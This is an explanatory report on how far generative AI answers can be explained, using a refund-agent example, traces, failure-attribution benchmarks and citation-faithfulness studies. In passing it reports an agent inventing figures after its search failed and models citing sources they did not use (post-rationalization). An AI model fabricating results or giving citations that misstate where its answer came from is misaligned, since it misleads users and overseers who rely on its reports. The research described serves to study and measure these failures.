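# How far the answers of generative AI can be explained, and which claims about them are warranted

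## What does it mean to explain an answer that a model generated?

Generative AI is software that produces new content, such as text, images or program code, in response to a request. Text generators usually run on a large language model, which is a neural network (in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers) that a developer has trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies use these models to answer customers, summarise files and handle claims, and the people who receive the answers sometimes want to know why they got them. Sellers often reply that the answers are "explainable", "traceable" or "evaluated". Those words can mean quite different things, and knowing how a particular answer was produced helps to tell which of them fits it.

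### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual vocabulary holds between 50,000 and 200,000 of them, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers who use these systems. Generation is a loop:

1. The software puts everything relevant to the request (instructions, the conversation, any documents) into one sequence of tokens, the context.
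2. The network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities.
3. The software draws one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities. This is sampling.
4. It adds that token to the end of the sequence and goes back to step 2, until the model produces an end marker or the text hits a length limit.

In Barolo's example, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign a probability of 8% to "participants" as the next token, 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and 3% to "students", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

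*Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes the formula for step 2 in words. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At T = 0.5 the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities is squared, so the ratio of "participants" to "women" goes from 8 to 6 to 64 to 36, and the text gets more predictable. Above T = 1 the differences between probabilities shrink. An operator could remove chance by always taking the top token, but Barolo notes that this gives dull, repetitive text, and most systems sample. The same request can therefore get different answers.

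A model generates the reasons it gives in the same token-by-token loop as the rest of its answer. If it states a decision and then writes "because", the decision is already part of the context it is continuing. The reason that follows may be true, but it is generated text and needs checking like the rest of the answer.

Many systems add material to the context before or while the model answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the context before the model answers. In an agent, the model itself chooses and calls tools, such as a search, a database lookup or a payment system, over several steps to complete a task. Each result goes back into the context for the next step. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), a guide by the company that develops the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously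 using tools in a loop".

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer asks to return a pair of headphones. The agent calls the order system, which returns a delivery date 41 days ago. It then searches the shop's policy documents and retrieves a passage that limits refunds to 30 days. The agent tells the customer that it can't give a refund "because the 30-day window has passed".

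The generation context of that refusal is everything supplied to the model to produce it: the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message, the order record and the policy passage, along with the model version and settings such as the temperature. (Anthropic uses "context" more narrowly, for the tokens alone. The version and settings are included here because changing either can change the answer.) The model helped shape this context by writing the search query that brought up the policy passage. A different query might have brought up a different passage, so explaining the refusal can also require explaining why the model searched for what it did. In long tasks, some agents also have the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. The model can then no longer use anything the summary left out.

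### Five things people call an explanation

If the customer asks for an explanation, the shop has several things it could hand over.

It could disclose that the system is a language model from a named developer, with access to orders and policies. The same description applies to every reply the agent has sent, including approvals, so it can't explain a refusal.

Explaining an answer could mean producing a record of the model's context. Engineers call the time-ordered record of an agent's run a trace. It contains the prompts, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results. If a trace shows that a document never entered the context, the document can't have influenced the answer, unless the model had learned its content in training. But a passage can be in the context without influencing the answer.

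An explanation could justify the content of the answer by pointing to the policy, the delivery date and the 11 days between the deadline and the request. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) separates this from the causal question of how the system produced the answer. Its example is a system that recommends a change to a patient's medication dose. The usual technical explanation lists how much each input changed the result, such as age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. This is meant to answer "How did the algorithm decide?". The practitioner wants to know "Why does this make sense?", which calls for clinical reasoning about this patient. Meske and colleagues want AI systems to supply more of this second kind of explanation alongside the first, and the need they describe is real. Still, a recommendation can make excellent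 clinical sense even when the system arrived at it through a quirk in its data.

An explanation of a refusal could report a score from an evaluator, a program that marks an answer against a stated criterion. The evaluator might rate the refusal as consistent with policy. It scores only the finished text, so two identical refusals would get the same score even if they had quite different origins.

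Or an explanation could try to identify what in the context and in the trained model caused a refusal when an approval was possible, and how it did so.

A full explanation of an answer has to be causal, because it covers all the causes that mattered and how they combined to produce that answer. Disclosure, records, justifications and scores offer partial support, which means they help a person understand or check an answer without establishing why the model produced it. A causal finding that covers only one of several influences also offers partial support.

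Partial support is often what people need most. A customer who wants to contest the refusal needs the policy text and the date on file. If the parcel in fact arrived three weeks ago, she can show that without anyone knowing how the model works internally. But a shop that suspects its agent of refusing some groups of customers more readily than others needs to know what is causing the refusals, even if every one of them is justified on paper.

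### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about explaining language software, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They credit the distinction to earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a developer can train an extra component on explanations that people wrote, and have it produce an explanation for each output of the main model. These explanations will read well, but nothing guarantees that they match what the main model did.

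The refund agent's stated reason is very plausible, since it cites a real rule and a true date. But suppose the order record also notes that this customer has returned four earlier purchases, and the model tends to refuse customers with such notes whatever the date. The stated reason would then be unfaithful, even though it would be just as convincing and the refusal just as correct under the policy.

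Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, will assume the explanation describes the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in court, because it carries unwarranted legal weight.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against measuring faithfulness by asking people to judge explanations, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject measuring it by whether explanations help people make better decisions. Suppose a system highlights the words on which an answer supposedly rests, but chooses random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing, rely more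 on those answers, and do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up, lists persuasion among the purposes of human explanations and concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, as Sun (2026) points out in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so researchers use proxies, each with its own assumptions. An engineer who has the model's files can print every number in the computation, but interpreting those numbers is difficult. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) makes the same point about the reasoning text that models write before answering: without a ground truth for the underlying reasoning, there is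 no gold-standard metric. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to score better on one measure of faithful reasoning text, and scores on other measures did not reliably improve. So when a company calls its explanations "faithful", the claim is not very informative unless the company names the test it used.

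Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies what it explains and so must lose something. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather judge faithfulness by degree, asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or type of input. That seems the right standard for most commercial claims, and it makes a full explanation the top of a scale rather than a minimum requirement.

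### What someone could claim about the refusal

A person at the shop might say the following things, starting with the weakest. The order is rough because a correct refusal doesn't require anyone to have kept a log.

1. The shop uses a language model that can look up orders and policies.
2. When the agent refused, its context contained the 30-day passage and the delivery date.
3. An evaluator marked the refusal as consistent with the policy.
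4. The refusal is correct: the policy allows 30 days, and 41 had gone by.
5. The policy passage made a refusal more likely.
6. The stated reason is faithful: the elapsed time drove the refusal, much as the sentence has it.
7. These were all the causes that mattered, and this is how they combined.

Paperwork and a calendar are enough to check whether the refusal was correct, but the shop has to experiment on the model to show that the passage made a refusal more likely.

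The basic experiment is a counterfactual test. An engineer changes one thing in the generation context, runs the model again many times, and measures whether the answer changes. For the refund agent she might keep the instructions, the message, the order record, the model version and the settings as they were, and take out only the policy passage. Say she gets these results (the numbers are invented):

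| Generation context | Runs | Refusals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy passage present | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Policy passage removed | 30 | 4 | 13% |

She needs many runs because sampling makes the agent's answers vary. Even with the passage, the agent approved the refund three times, so one rerun in each condition could easily have misled her. Thirty runs per condition is still a small sample, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. The usual 95% intervals are about 74% to 97% with the passage and about 5% to 30% without it.

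This is good evidence that the passage made refusal much more likely for this request, with this model and these settings. Logging alone could not have established that causal effect. The four refusals without the passage had some other cause, perhaps a tendency learned in training or a line in the shop's instructions. At that rate, up to four of the 27 refusals with the passage might have happened anyway, and the customer can't tell from the rates whether hers was one of them.

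Removing the passage is also a crude test. Researchers test whether part of an input matters in two ways. They delete that part and check whether the model's confidence drops, and they keep only that part and check whether the answer stays the same. Sun warns that such interventions may produce inputs unlike those the model normally gets, take away useful context, or detect only one kind of dependence. All three problems apply to the shop. An agent given no policy is in an unusual situation and may approve refunds only because nothing forbids them, so replacing the passage with one on an unrelated policy would be a fairer comparison. And if the shop's standing instructions also mentioned the 30-day limit, deleting the passage might change nothing, even though the limit caused every refusal.

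The largest gap is between the claim that the passage made refusal more likely and the claim that the model reasoned from the passage as a clerk would. A clerk reads the limit, works out how many days have passed, and refuses because that number exceeds the limit. The result of 27 against 4 is consistent with this reasoning, but it is equally consistent with a model that tends to refuse whenever its context contains strict-sounding language about refunds, and that would have refused on day 12 as well.

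Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, addresses a similar problem about human decisions. Researchers give a language model a person's choice, say between two gambles, and the model writes an account of why the person made it. Wang asks whether the model has explained the person's choice, not whether anyone can explain the model's own answers. The paper is a position paper with no new experiment. It argues that models should get credit "for the strongest claim their evidence warrants, and no stronger". A model earns credit for prediction if it predicts choices that it hasn't seen before, and for producing rationales if readers or experts find its accounts coherent and plausible. Credit for explanation requires evidence that ties the account to a stated target, such as sensitivity to losses, and that distinguishes it from weaker rivals, such as a system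 that predicts the choice and then adds a rationale from textbook psychology.

The rule applies easily enough to the refund agent. The explanation being tested is that the agent compares dates, and the rival explanation is that it refuses whenever it sees strict refund language. Removing the passage can't distinguish the two, because the refusals would stop in either case. The shop can distinguish them by leaving the passage in place and changing the delivery date to 12 days ago. If refusals stay near 27 in 30, the elapsed time wasn't causing them, whatever the agent told the customer. If they fall to almost none, the agent's stated reason has passed a test that it could have failed, though the shop would still want to repeat the runs without the note about earlier returns.

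## What do an agent's logs and traces establish?

Before the shop can run a counterfactual test on the refund agent, it has to find out from the trace what the context contained. A trace can be nearly complete or nearly empty, depending on which recording options the developer turned on, and a company can call its agent "traceable" either way.

### What a trace records

Many tools for building agents can write traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own operation. A trace in this format is a tree of spans. Each span covers one piece of work, such as a call to the model, and records its start and end times and a list of named values. If one piece of work sets off another, the span for the second sits below the span for the first in the tree.

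Two documents define the names for generative AI: OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Four of the span types cover what the refund agent does:

- An `invoke_agent` span covers a whole run. It holds the agent's name and version, the model that the application asked for, the model that actually responded, and settings such as the temperature.
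- A `chat` span covers one call to the model.
- An `execute_tool` span covers one tool call and holds the tool's name.
- A `retrieval` span covers one search for documents and identifies the collection that the agent searched.

Under the conventions, software doesn't record the standing instructions, messages, model output, search queries, retrieved documents, tool arguments or tool results unless someone turns that on. This default is reasonable because, as OpenTelemetry points out, this text is often sensitive and bulky, and privacy rules may restrict who can store it. For live systems where that is a concern, the project recommends storing the text separately and putting a reference to it in the span. With the default settings, a shop's trace shows that the agent called the order system at 10:02 and waited 0.3 seconds, but not the delivery date the system returned.

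Even full recording can leave gaps. For each retrieved document, the conventions call for at least an identifier and a relevance score. If the shop edits its policy page but keeps the old identifier, these won't show which wording the agent read. The recording software may also cut long messages short. It may not cover every tool automatically, so developers have to add recording for some calls by hand. If a tool call is missing from a trace, the agent may still have made it.

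The conventions are also unfinished. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), version 1.40 introduced the retrieval span, so software written for earlier versions has no standard way to record a document search. The project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that repository still had no official release on August 21, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

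Microsoft's transparency note for Foundry Agent Service, a platform for building and running agents, describes a Thread, which stores a conversation as a list of Messages, and a Run, which is one activation of the agent on a Thread. The Run Steps list the tools the agent called and the messages it created during a Run. The platform automatically truncates conversations to fit the model's context, so a stored Thread may contain messages that were not in the model's context when it answered. Someone who reads only the Thread could wrongly conclude that the model received them but did not use them.

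### A trace of the refusal

Here is a trace of the headphones refusal, with invented details. The customer wrote on 12 April 2026.

| Span | Recorded by default | Recorded if the shop opts in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `invoke_agent` | Agent version 3.2, model name, temperature 0.7 | Standing instructions; the customer's message |
| 2. `chat` | Token counts | Output: look up order 58213 |
| 3. `execute_tool` | Tool name: order_lookup | Result: headphones, delivered 2 March; note: four earlier returns |
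| 4. `chat` | Token counts | Output: search the policies for "refund time limit" |
| 5. `retrieval` | Collection: shop-policies | returns-policy-v7 (score 0.91); faulty-goods-v2 (score 0.74) |
| 6. `chat` | Token counts | Input: all of the above, with the text of both passages. Output: the refusal, "because the 30-day window has passed" |

With the right-hand column filled in, the shop can establish that the agent received version 7 of the returns policy, that the delivery date of 2 March came from the order system, and that the agent searched the policies before it refused. If a separate document gives loyalty members 60 days, the trace also shows that the search didn't return it, which answers a member who asks why the agent didn't apply her 60 days.

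The trace doesn't show why the model looked up the order before it searched the policies, or why it searched for a time limit rather than for exceptions. It also doesn't show why the returns policy influenced the answer more than the passage on faulty goods did, or whether the note about earlier returns mattered. The scores of 0.91 and 0.74 measure how well each passage matched the query, not how much it influenced the answer. The search system computed them before the model read either passage.

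*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to find airflow figures for two products in a YouTube video. Its search component reported that it hadn't found the numbers, but the agent still gave the final answer "1325, 1250". Since no tool had returned those figures, a reader of the trace can tell that the model made them up. It is harder to tell why the model didn't say that it had failed to find them. Comments in the trace mention an instruction not to give up, which seems a likely cause, but someone would have to remove the instruction and run the agent again to find out.

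The trace explains a decision more completely when ordinary software made it than when the model did, because the model's steps have no readable rule behind them. Suppose the shop's code blocks every refund above €500 without consulting the model. A log entry showing that this rule fired on a €620 refund explains the block, because anyone can read the rule and see that it required this result.

### How Microsoft and Salesforce describe their logs

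Microsoft's transparency note lists "Opaque decision-making processes" among the limitations of its agent service. It warns that users may struggle to understand why an agent chose certain tools, which makes the agent's output harder to verify. Under best practices, the same note recommends recording prompts, model steps and tool calls with OpenTelemetry, and claims this enables "reconstruction of the agent's reasoning process".

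The two statements are compatible if "reasoning process" means the order of events: the agent looked up the order, searched the policies, then refused. A trace with text recording turned on shows that sequence, which is enough for the practical jobs Microsoft lists next to the phrase, such as isolating faults and tuning prompts. If "reasoning process" means why the model chose one tool over another, the log doesn't show it, and the note comes close to saying so in its list of limitations.

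Salesforce made a stronger claim in November 2025, when it announced monitoring tools for Agentforce, its agent platform. It called deployed agents "black boxes" and promised that the tools would work by "revealing exactly how agents make decisions". Gary Lerhaupt, the vice president in charge of the product, told VentureBeat that it captures "the full telemetry and reasoning behind every agentic interaction".

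The log, which Salesforce calls the Session Tracing Data Model, holds user inputs, agent responses, reasoning steps, calls to the language model and guardrail checks (tests that can stop an agent from doing or writing something). Most of this is an ordinary trace, and it supports the modest claim of a customer quoted in the announcement, that his company can see how the AI handles each request "step by step". Only the reasoning steps could support the stronger claim that the log shows "exactly how agents make decisions", and the announcement doesn't define them. They may be text that the model wrote on its way to an answer, or the stages that the platform moved the request through. A list of stages would only record what happened. Written reasoning would be more informative, but it supports the stronger claim only if it is faithful, which recording it doesn't ensure.

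The products can still be useful. Ryan Teeples of 1-800Accountant, an early customer, told VentureBeat that the tools helped his company diagnose problems it would otherwise have missed. His testimonial comes from a product launch, but it's easy to believe, since a company can find a broken lookup or a missing document without knowing why the model behaves as it does.

The vendors also could not simply have supplied the missing part with existing explanation methods. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, finds that methods designed for single predictions work poorly for agents, with significant gaps for tool use and memory.

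### Can anyone find the cause of a failure in a trace?

If a trace were enough to explain what an agent did, a careful reader could at least use it to find where a failed run went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test of it, Who&When, a dataset of 184 labelled failures from 127 systems. In each system, several agents worked together on a question that required tools such as web search. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, but human engineers built one, Magentic-One, whose logs had up to 130 steps.

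The dataset uses a causal definition. An agent's mistaken action at a given step is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded with a correct action in its place. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure.

Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs and judging what would have happened. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. Before discussing their labels, they were unsure of between 15% and 30% of them. The definition also lets the steps after t change "to ensure correctness". A label therefore means that the run could have succeeded after the fix if everything later had gone well. This is a weaker claim than saying that these particular agents would have succeeded.

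Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o and compared three methods. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the mistake until one step was left. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% correct on average. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but with only 14.2% correct. On the systems that an algorithm had assembled, reading the whole log at once found the right step 12.5% to 13.5% of the time, which is worse than the 19% expected from random guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods came close to 0%. Stronger reasoning models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, gave no consistent improvement.

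Across all the failures of the hand-built system, each method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though each was often wrong about individual cases. So a shop is more likely to learn from its traces which component goes wrong most often than a customer is to learn what happened in her case.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gave models a different task, which was to find the errors in an agent's trace and name their types. The 148 OpenTelemetry traces came from agents that researched questions on the web or fixed bugs in software. Human annotators marked 841 errors in them, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the place and the type right for 18% of the errors it reported on the research traces and 5% on the software traces. The software traces averaged over 600,000 tokens, which was too long for the context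 of three of the eight models. Most of the models were nearly unable to recognise when an agent had picked the wrong tool, though o3 did much better. That problem is close to the "why this tool?" question that worries Microsoft's users. But the labels cover every error, including formatting slips that made no difference to the outcome, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can find what caused a failure.

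Newer models didn't solve the problem by themselves. When Madvil and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 whole TRAIL traces in 2026, it scored 14.6% on the research traces and 1.4% on the software ones. When they had the same model judge each span separately and added some checks on the whole run, the scores rose to 61.6% and 63.8%. This change of procedure produced an impressive gain, but Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation software, and they tested their own system. The score is also only the share of reported errors that match a label, so missed errors don't lower it.

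They also found faults in the labels. In one trace, the model repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators placed the error in the tool's span at steps 4 and 5 and in the model's span at steps 6 and 7, although the same failure occurred at all four steps. Either choice is defensible, so an error does not always have a single correct location in a trace.

Work on finding the decisive step has progressed too. *FALAT* (2026), which follows the dependencies between steps instead of asking a model to judge the whole log, finds the step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) first filters out irrelevant parts of the trace and reports identifying the correct agent 72.3% of the time and the correct step 50.0% of the time. These results are far above those of 2025, but the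 set-ups may differ, so the figures don't show a clean trend. The best of these methods still names the wrong step about half the time.

Papers from October 2026 start from the difficulty of finding where an agent's run went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) says that model judges may be unreliable over long runs and that human step labels are costly and often ambiguous. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examines whether models are unable to attribute failures at all, or encode the right answer internally but fail to express it when prompted.

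Results also depend on what the log contains, so the problem of defaults applies here too. The TraceElephant benchmark, introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), has traces that include each agent's inputs and context, where earlier logs often had only outputs. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a separate benchmark that shows models the same run with varying amounts of evidence removed, reports that TraceElephant's full traces brought gains of up to 76.5%. That is the best case, but some gain is expected, because it is hard to tell whether an agent misread a document if the log doesn't include it.

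If a method identified the step where every failed run went wrong, an engineer would know what to fix, but not why the model produced that step. The headphones refusal was correct under the policy, so there is no mistaken step to find.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

Replay lets the shop test what it could otherwise only guess from reading the trace. An engineer loads the recorded run up to some step, changes that step, and lets the agent continue from there. *TelemetrySuffBench* describes two systems that use this kind of counterfactual test. AgenTracer replays runs and inserts faults, which produces training examples in which the cause of the failure is known. REFLECT repairs a suspected cause and replays the run to see whether the failure goes away. When faults are inserted, experts don't have to guess the cause, but the faults may not resemble the mistakes that agents make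 on their own.

Suppose the shop wants to know whether the note about four earlier returns influenced the refusal. It can delete the note from the order lookup's result and then continue in two ways. It can keep the later search and its results exactly as recorded, so that the model only writes the final answer. Or it can let the agent run its own search again. With 30 runs in each condition, it might get these results (again invented):

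| Order record | Recorded search kept | Agent searches again |
|---|---|---|
| Note present | 27 refusals | 26 refusals |
| Note removed | 26 refusals | 11 refusals |

Removing the note barely changes how often the agent refuses when the recorded search is kept, but it cuts refusals by more than half when the agent can search again. The note therefore mattered mainly because it changed what the agent searched for. If the engineer had tested only the final step, she would have concluded that the note had almost no effect. She can now see from the queries in the new traces what the agent searches for without the note. She couldn't have learned any of this from the original trace, where the query is just "refund time limit".

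Several things can prevent an exact replay of a run. First, the model may have changed. An application might request "gpt-4" and get a response from "gpt-4-0613", a dated version of it, so the OpenTelemetry conventions have separate fields for the two names. If the provider has since withdrawn that version, the shop can only experiment on a different model, and the results may not apply to the one that refused the refund. This would be the most serious obstacle for a customer who complains a year later, because more runs can't fix it.

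Live data may also change before the replay. For example, the order record may gain an entry, the policy may be revised, or a web page may disappear. The shop can give the agent the recorded tool results instead, if it opted in to storing them, but the altered run may make a call that the original run didn't. If the agent searches for "exceptions to the refund limit" for the first time, the trace has no result to return, and the shop has to query today's documents or make up a reply. For tools that act on the world, such as one that pays out refunds, the shop needs a simulated version anyway.

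Some providers accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws in sampling, but according to OpenTelemetry, requests with the same seed are only "more likely" to return the same result. Part of the reason is that computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations matters. For example, in standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A busy server may group requests differently at different times, which can change the order in which it adds numbers inside the network. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and every later token then follows from a different text. This can happen even at a temperature of zero.

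In a counterfactual test, the engineer compares refusal rates, so she doesn't need to reproduce the original refusal word for word. She can mostly make up for numerical noise by doing more runs in each condition.

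## Do citations show where an answer came from?

A customer can follow a citation, even though she can't replay the shop's agent with one step changed. Suppose the agent writes "I can't refund the headphones because the 30-day window has passed [1]", and [1] links to the returns policy. The link could be dead, or the page could contain no 30-day limit. The page could also state the limit but not have affected the refusal, because the model would have written the same sentence without it.

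She can find out whether the source exists by clicking, and whether it supports the sentence by reading. Reading can't tell her whether the source caused the model to write the sentence, because a passage looks the same whether the model used it or ignored it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model had the document in its context, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal influence on the statement. (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation.)

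A source can support an answer without having caused it. A model may answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany from what it learned in training, then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. A source can also cause an answer that it contradicts. The refund agent might misread a passage that gives loyalty members 60 days and tell a member that she has 30. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls attribution "corroborative" when it identifies sources that support a statement and "contributive" when it identifies sources that caused it. A company that promises to link every answer to its source could mean either, and may have evidence only of support.

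### How citations get into an answer

In many systems the model writes the citations itself, because a developer has instructed or trained it to add markers as it writes. Each marker comes after the words it is meant to account for, so the model can pick whichever passage fits what it has already written.

In other systems, software adds the citations afterwards by comparing each finished sentence with a set of documents and attaching the closest match. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful "by design" because the matching is separate from the writing. The software would attach the same citation whether the model had copied the 30-day limit from the policy or recalled it from training, so the match is not evidence that the model used the policy.

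Matching sources to an answer after it is written can still improve the citations for a reader who wants to check a claim. While building a retrieval product, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran found that models often cited the wrong source, so in *CiteFix* they correct the citations afterwards. This makes the cited page more likely to support the sentence, but it doesn't show what led the model to write that sentence.

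Some developers have the model select its evidence before it writes the answer. If the writing step then receives only the selected passages, the rejected ones can't directly influence the wording. But the model can still draw on its training, so a developer would have to test whether it used the selected passages.

### How often do citations support the text?

Links in AI-written reports now mostly work. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 130 research questions to web-searching agents built on 14 models. A program extracted each cited claim and fetched the cited page. A model judge, which is a language model working from a written rubric, then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific facts. Some of the results:

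| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Cited pages supported the models' claims less often when the models could search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the claim fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked, and the cited pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages.

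Strict scoring probably lowered these figures. A citation at the end of a passage was treated as covering every uncited sentence before it, so a model lost marks if the citation applied only to the last sentence. The judge also counted "uncertain" as a failure. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, a small sample for thousands of citations.

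Other audits give quite different numbers. *DeepTRACE* (2025), which covered public systems including Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites a test on 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, where the best system scored only 65% on citation quality. The audits differ in their questions, systems and definitions of support, so their results can't establish a trend. Even in the most favourable of these benchmarks, between about one citation in 17 and one in five was unsupported, depending on the system.

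Restricting a shop's agent to the shop's own pages doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Microsoft warns users of Copilot Studio, its tool for building such agents, that the generative answers feature doesn't check accuracy and that answers may include content from websites other than the one selected, despite measures to prevent this. Like the audits, automatic groundedness scores check whether sources support an answer but don't test what caused it.

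### Did the model use the source it cited?

Wallat and colleagues tested cause by planting words in the wrong place. Their model was Command R+, which the company Cohere had trained specifically to answer from documents, and their questions came from real users and had answers in Wikipedia. The test went like this:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers take a short statement that the model cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different passage.
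3. The model answers again with the doctored passage in its context.
4. The researchers count how often it now cites the doctored passage for that statement.

A citation that reflects where the answer came from shouldn't move, because two words at the end of an unrelated text give the model no information about penguins. The model cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random article (116 of the 936 in which the old statement reappeared), in 57% when it was a relevant passage that the model had previously left uncited, and in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, meaning that the model produces an answer first and then finds a passage to go with it.

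Wallat and colleagues' abstract gives the result as "up to 57% of the citations", which is broader than their test can support. The 57% measures how often planted words attracted a citation, and ordinary passages have no planted words. The result shows that the model's citations often follow surface wording, but it doesn't estimate how many everyday citations point to passages the model didn't use. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one model and assumed the planted text didn't change how it arrived at its answer.

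Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Unlike the original test, theirs also measured how often the model cited the same passage with nothing planted in it. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there.

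For relevant but uncited passages, planting moved the citation in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on questions answered from other web text. These effects are real but far smaller than 57%. Comparing against results with nothing planted mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. If any citation of the doctored passage counted, the rate was 79% to 90%, but it was 100% with nothing planted, because the researchers had picked passages that the model already cited. Counting only citations for the planted statement, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also describe counting by statement, so this doesn't simply invalidate their 55%.

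Other developers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better than the original. This is unsurprising, since their training didn't reward citing the passage that the model had used. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the whole test can be read more charitably, because the doctored passage does contain the planted words, and a model that cites it may just be obeying an instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check individual cases to see how often this applied.

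In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) avoid this ambiguity by changing a fact instead of a citation. They take a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. If the model repeats the false number, it used the passages, and if it gives the original, it answered from its training. Asked when the Seljuk Empire began, with passages edited to say 1866, one model still wrote 1037 and cited two of the edited passages as support.

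Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from training, so the passages determined the number in the large majority of cases. This is a better result than the planting test suggests. Even when Qwen2.5-7B could give the date without any passages, it followed the edited ones 191 times out of 220. But most of the claims that came from training also carried citations. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), 89% to 100% of them did, about the same as for claims taken from the passages, so a reader can't use citations to tell the two apart.

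These percentages depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, moving the date by 2 to 5 years gave 4.6%, and moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. A model that rejects an absurd date is behaving sensibly and may have read the passage correctly. Abbas and colleagues also found that their first version had left dates in passage titles unchanged, so the model could still read the true year. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%, so small details of such a test can affect the result as much as the choice of model.

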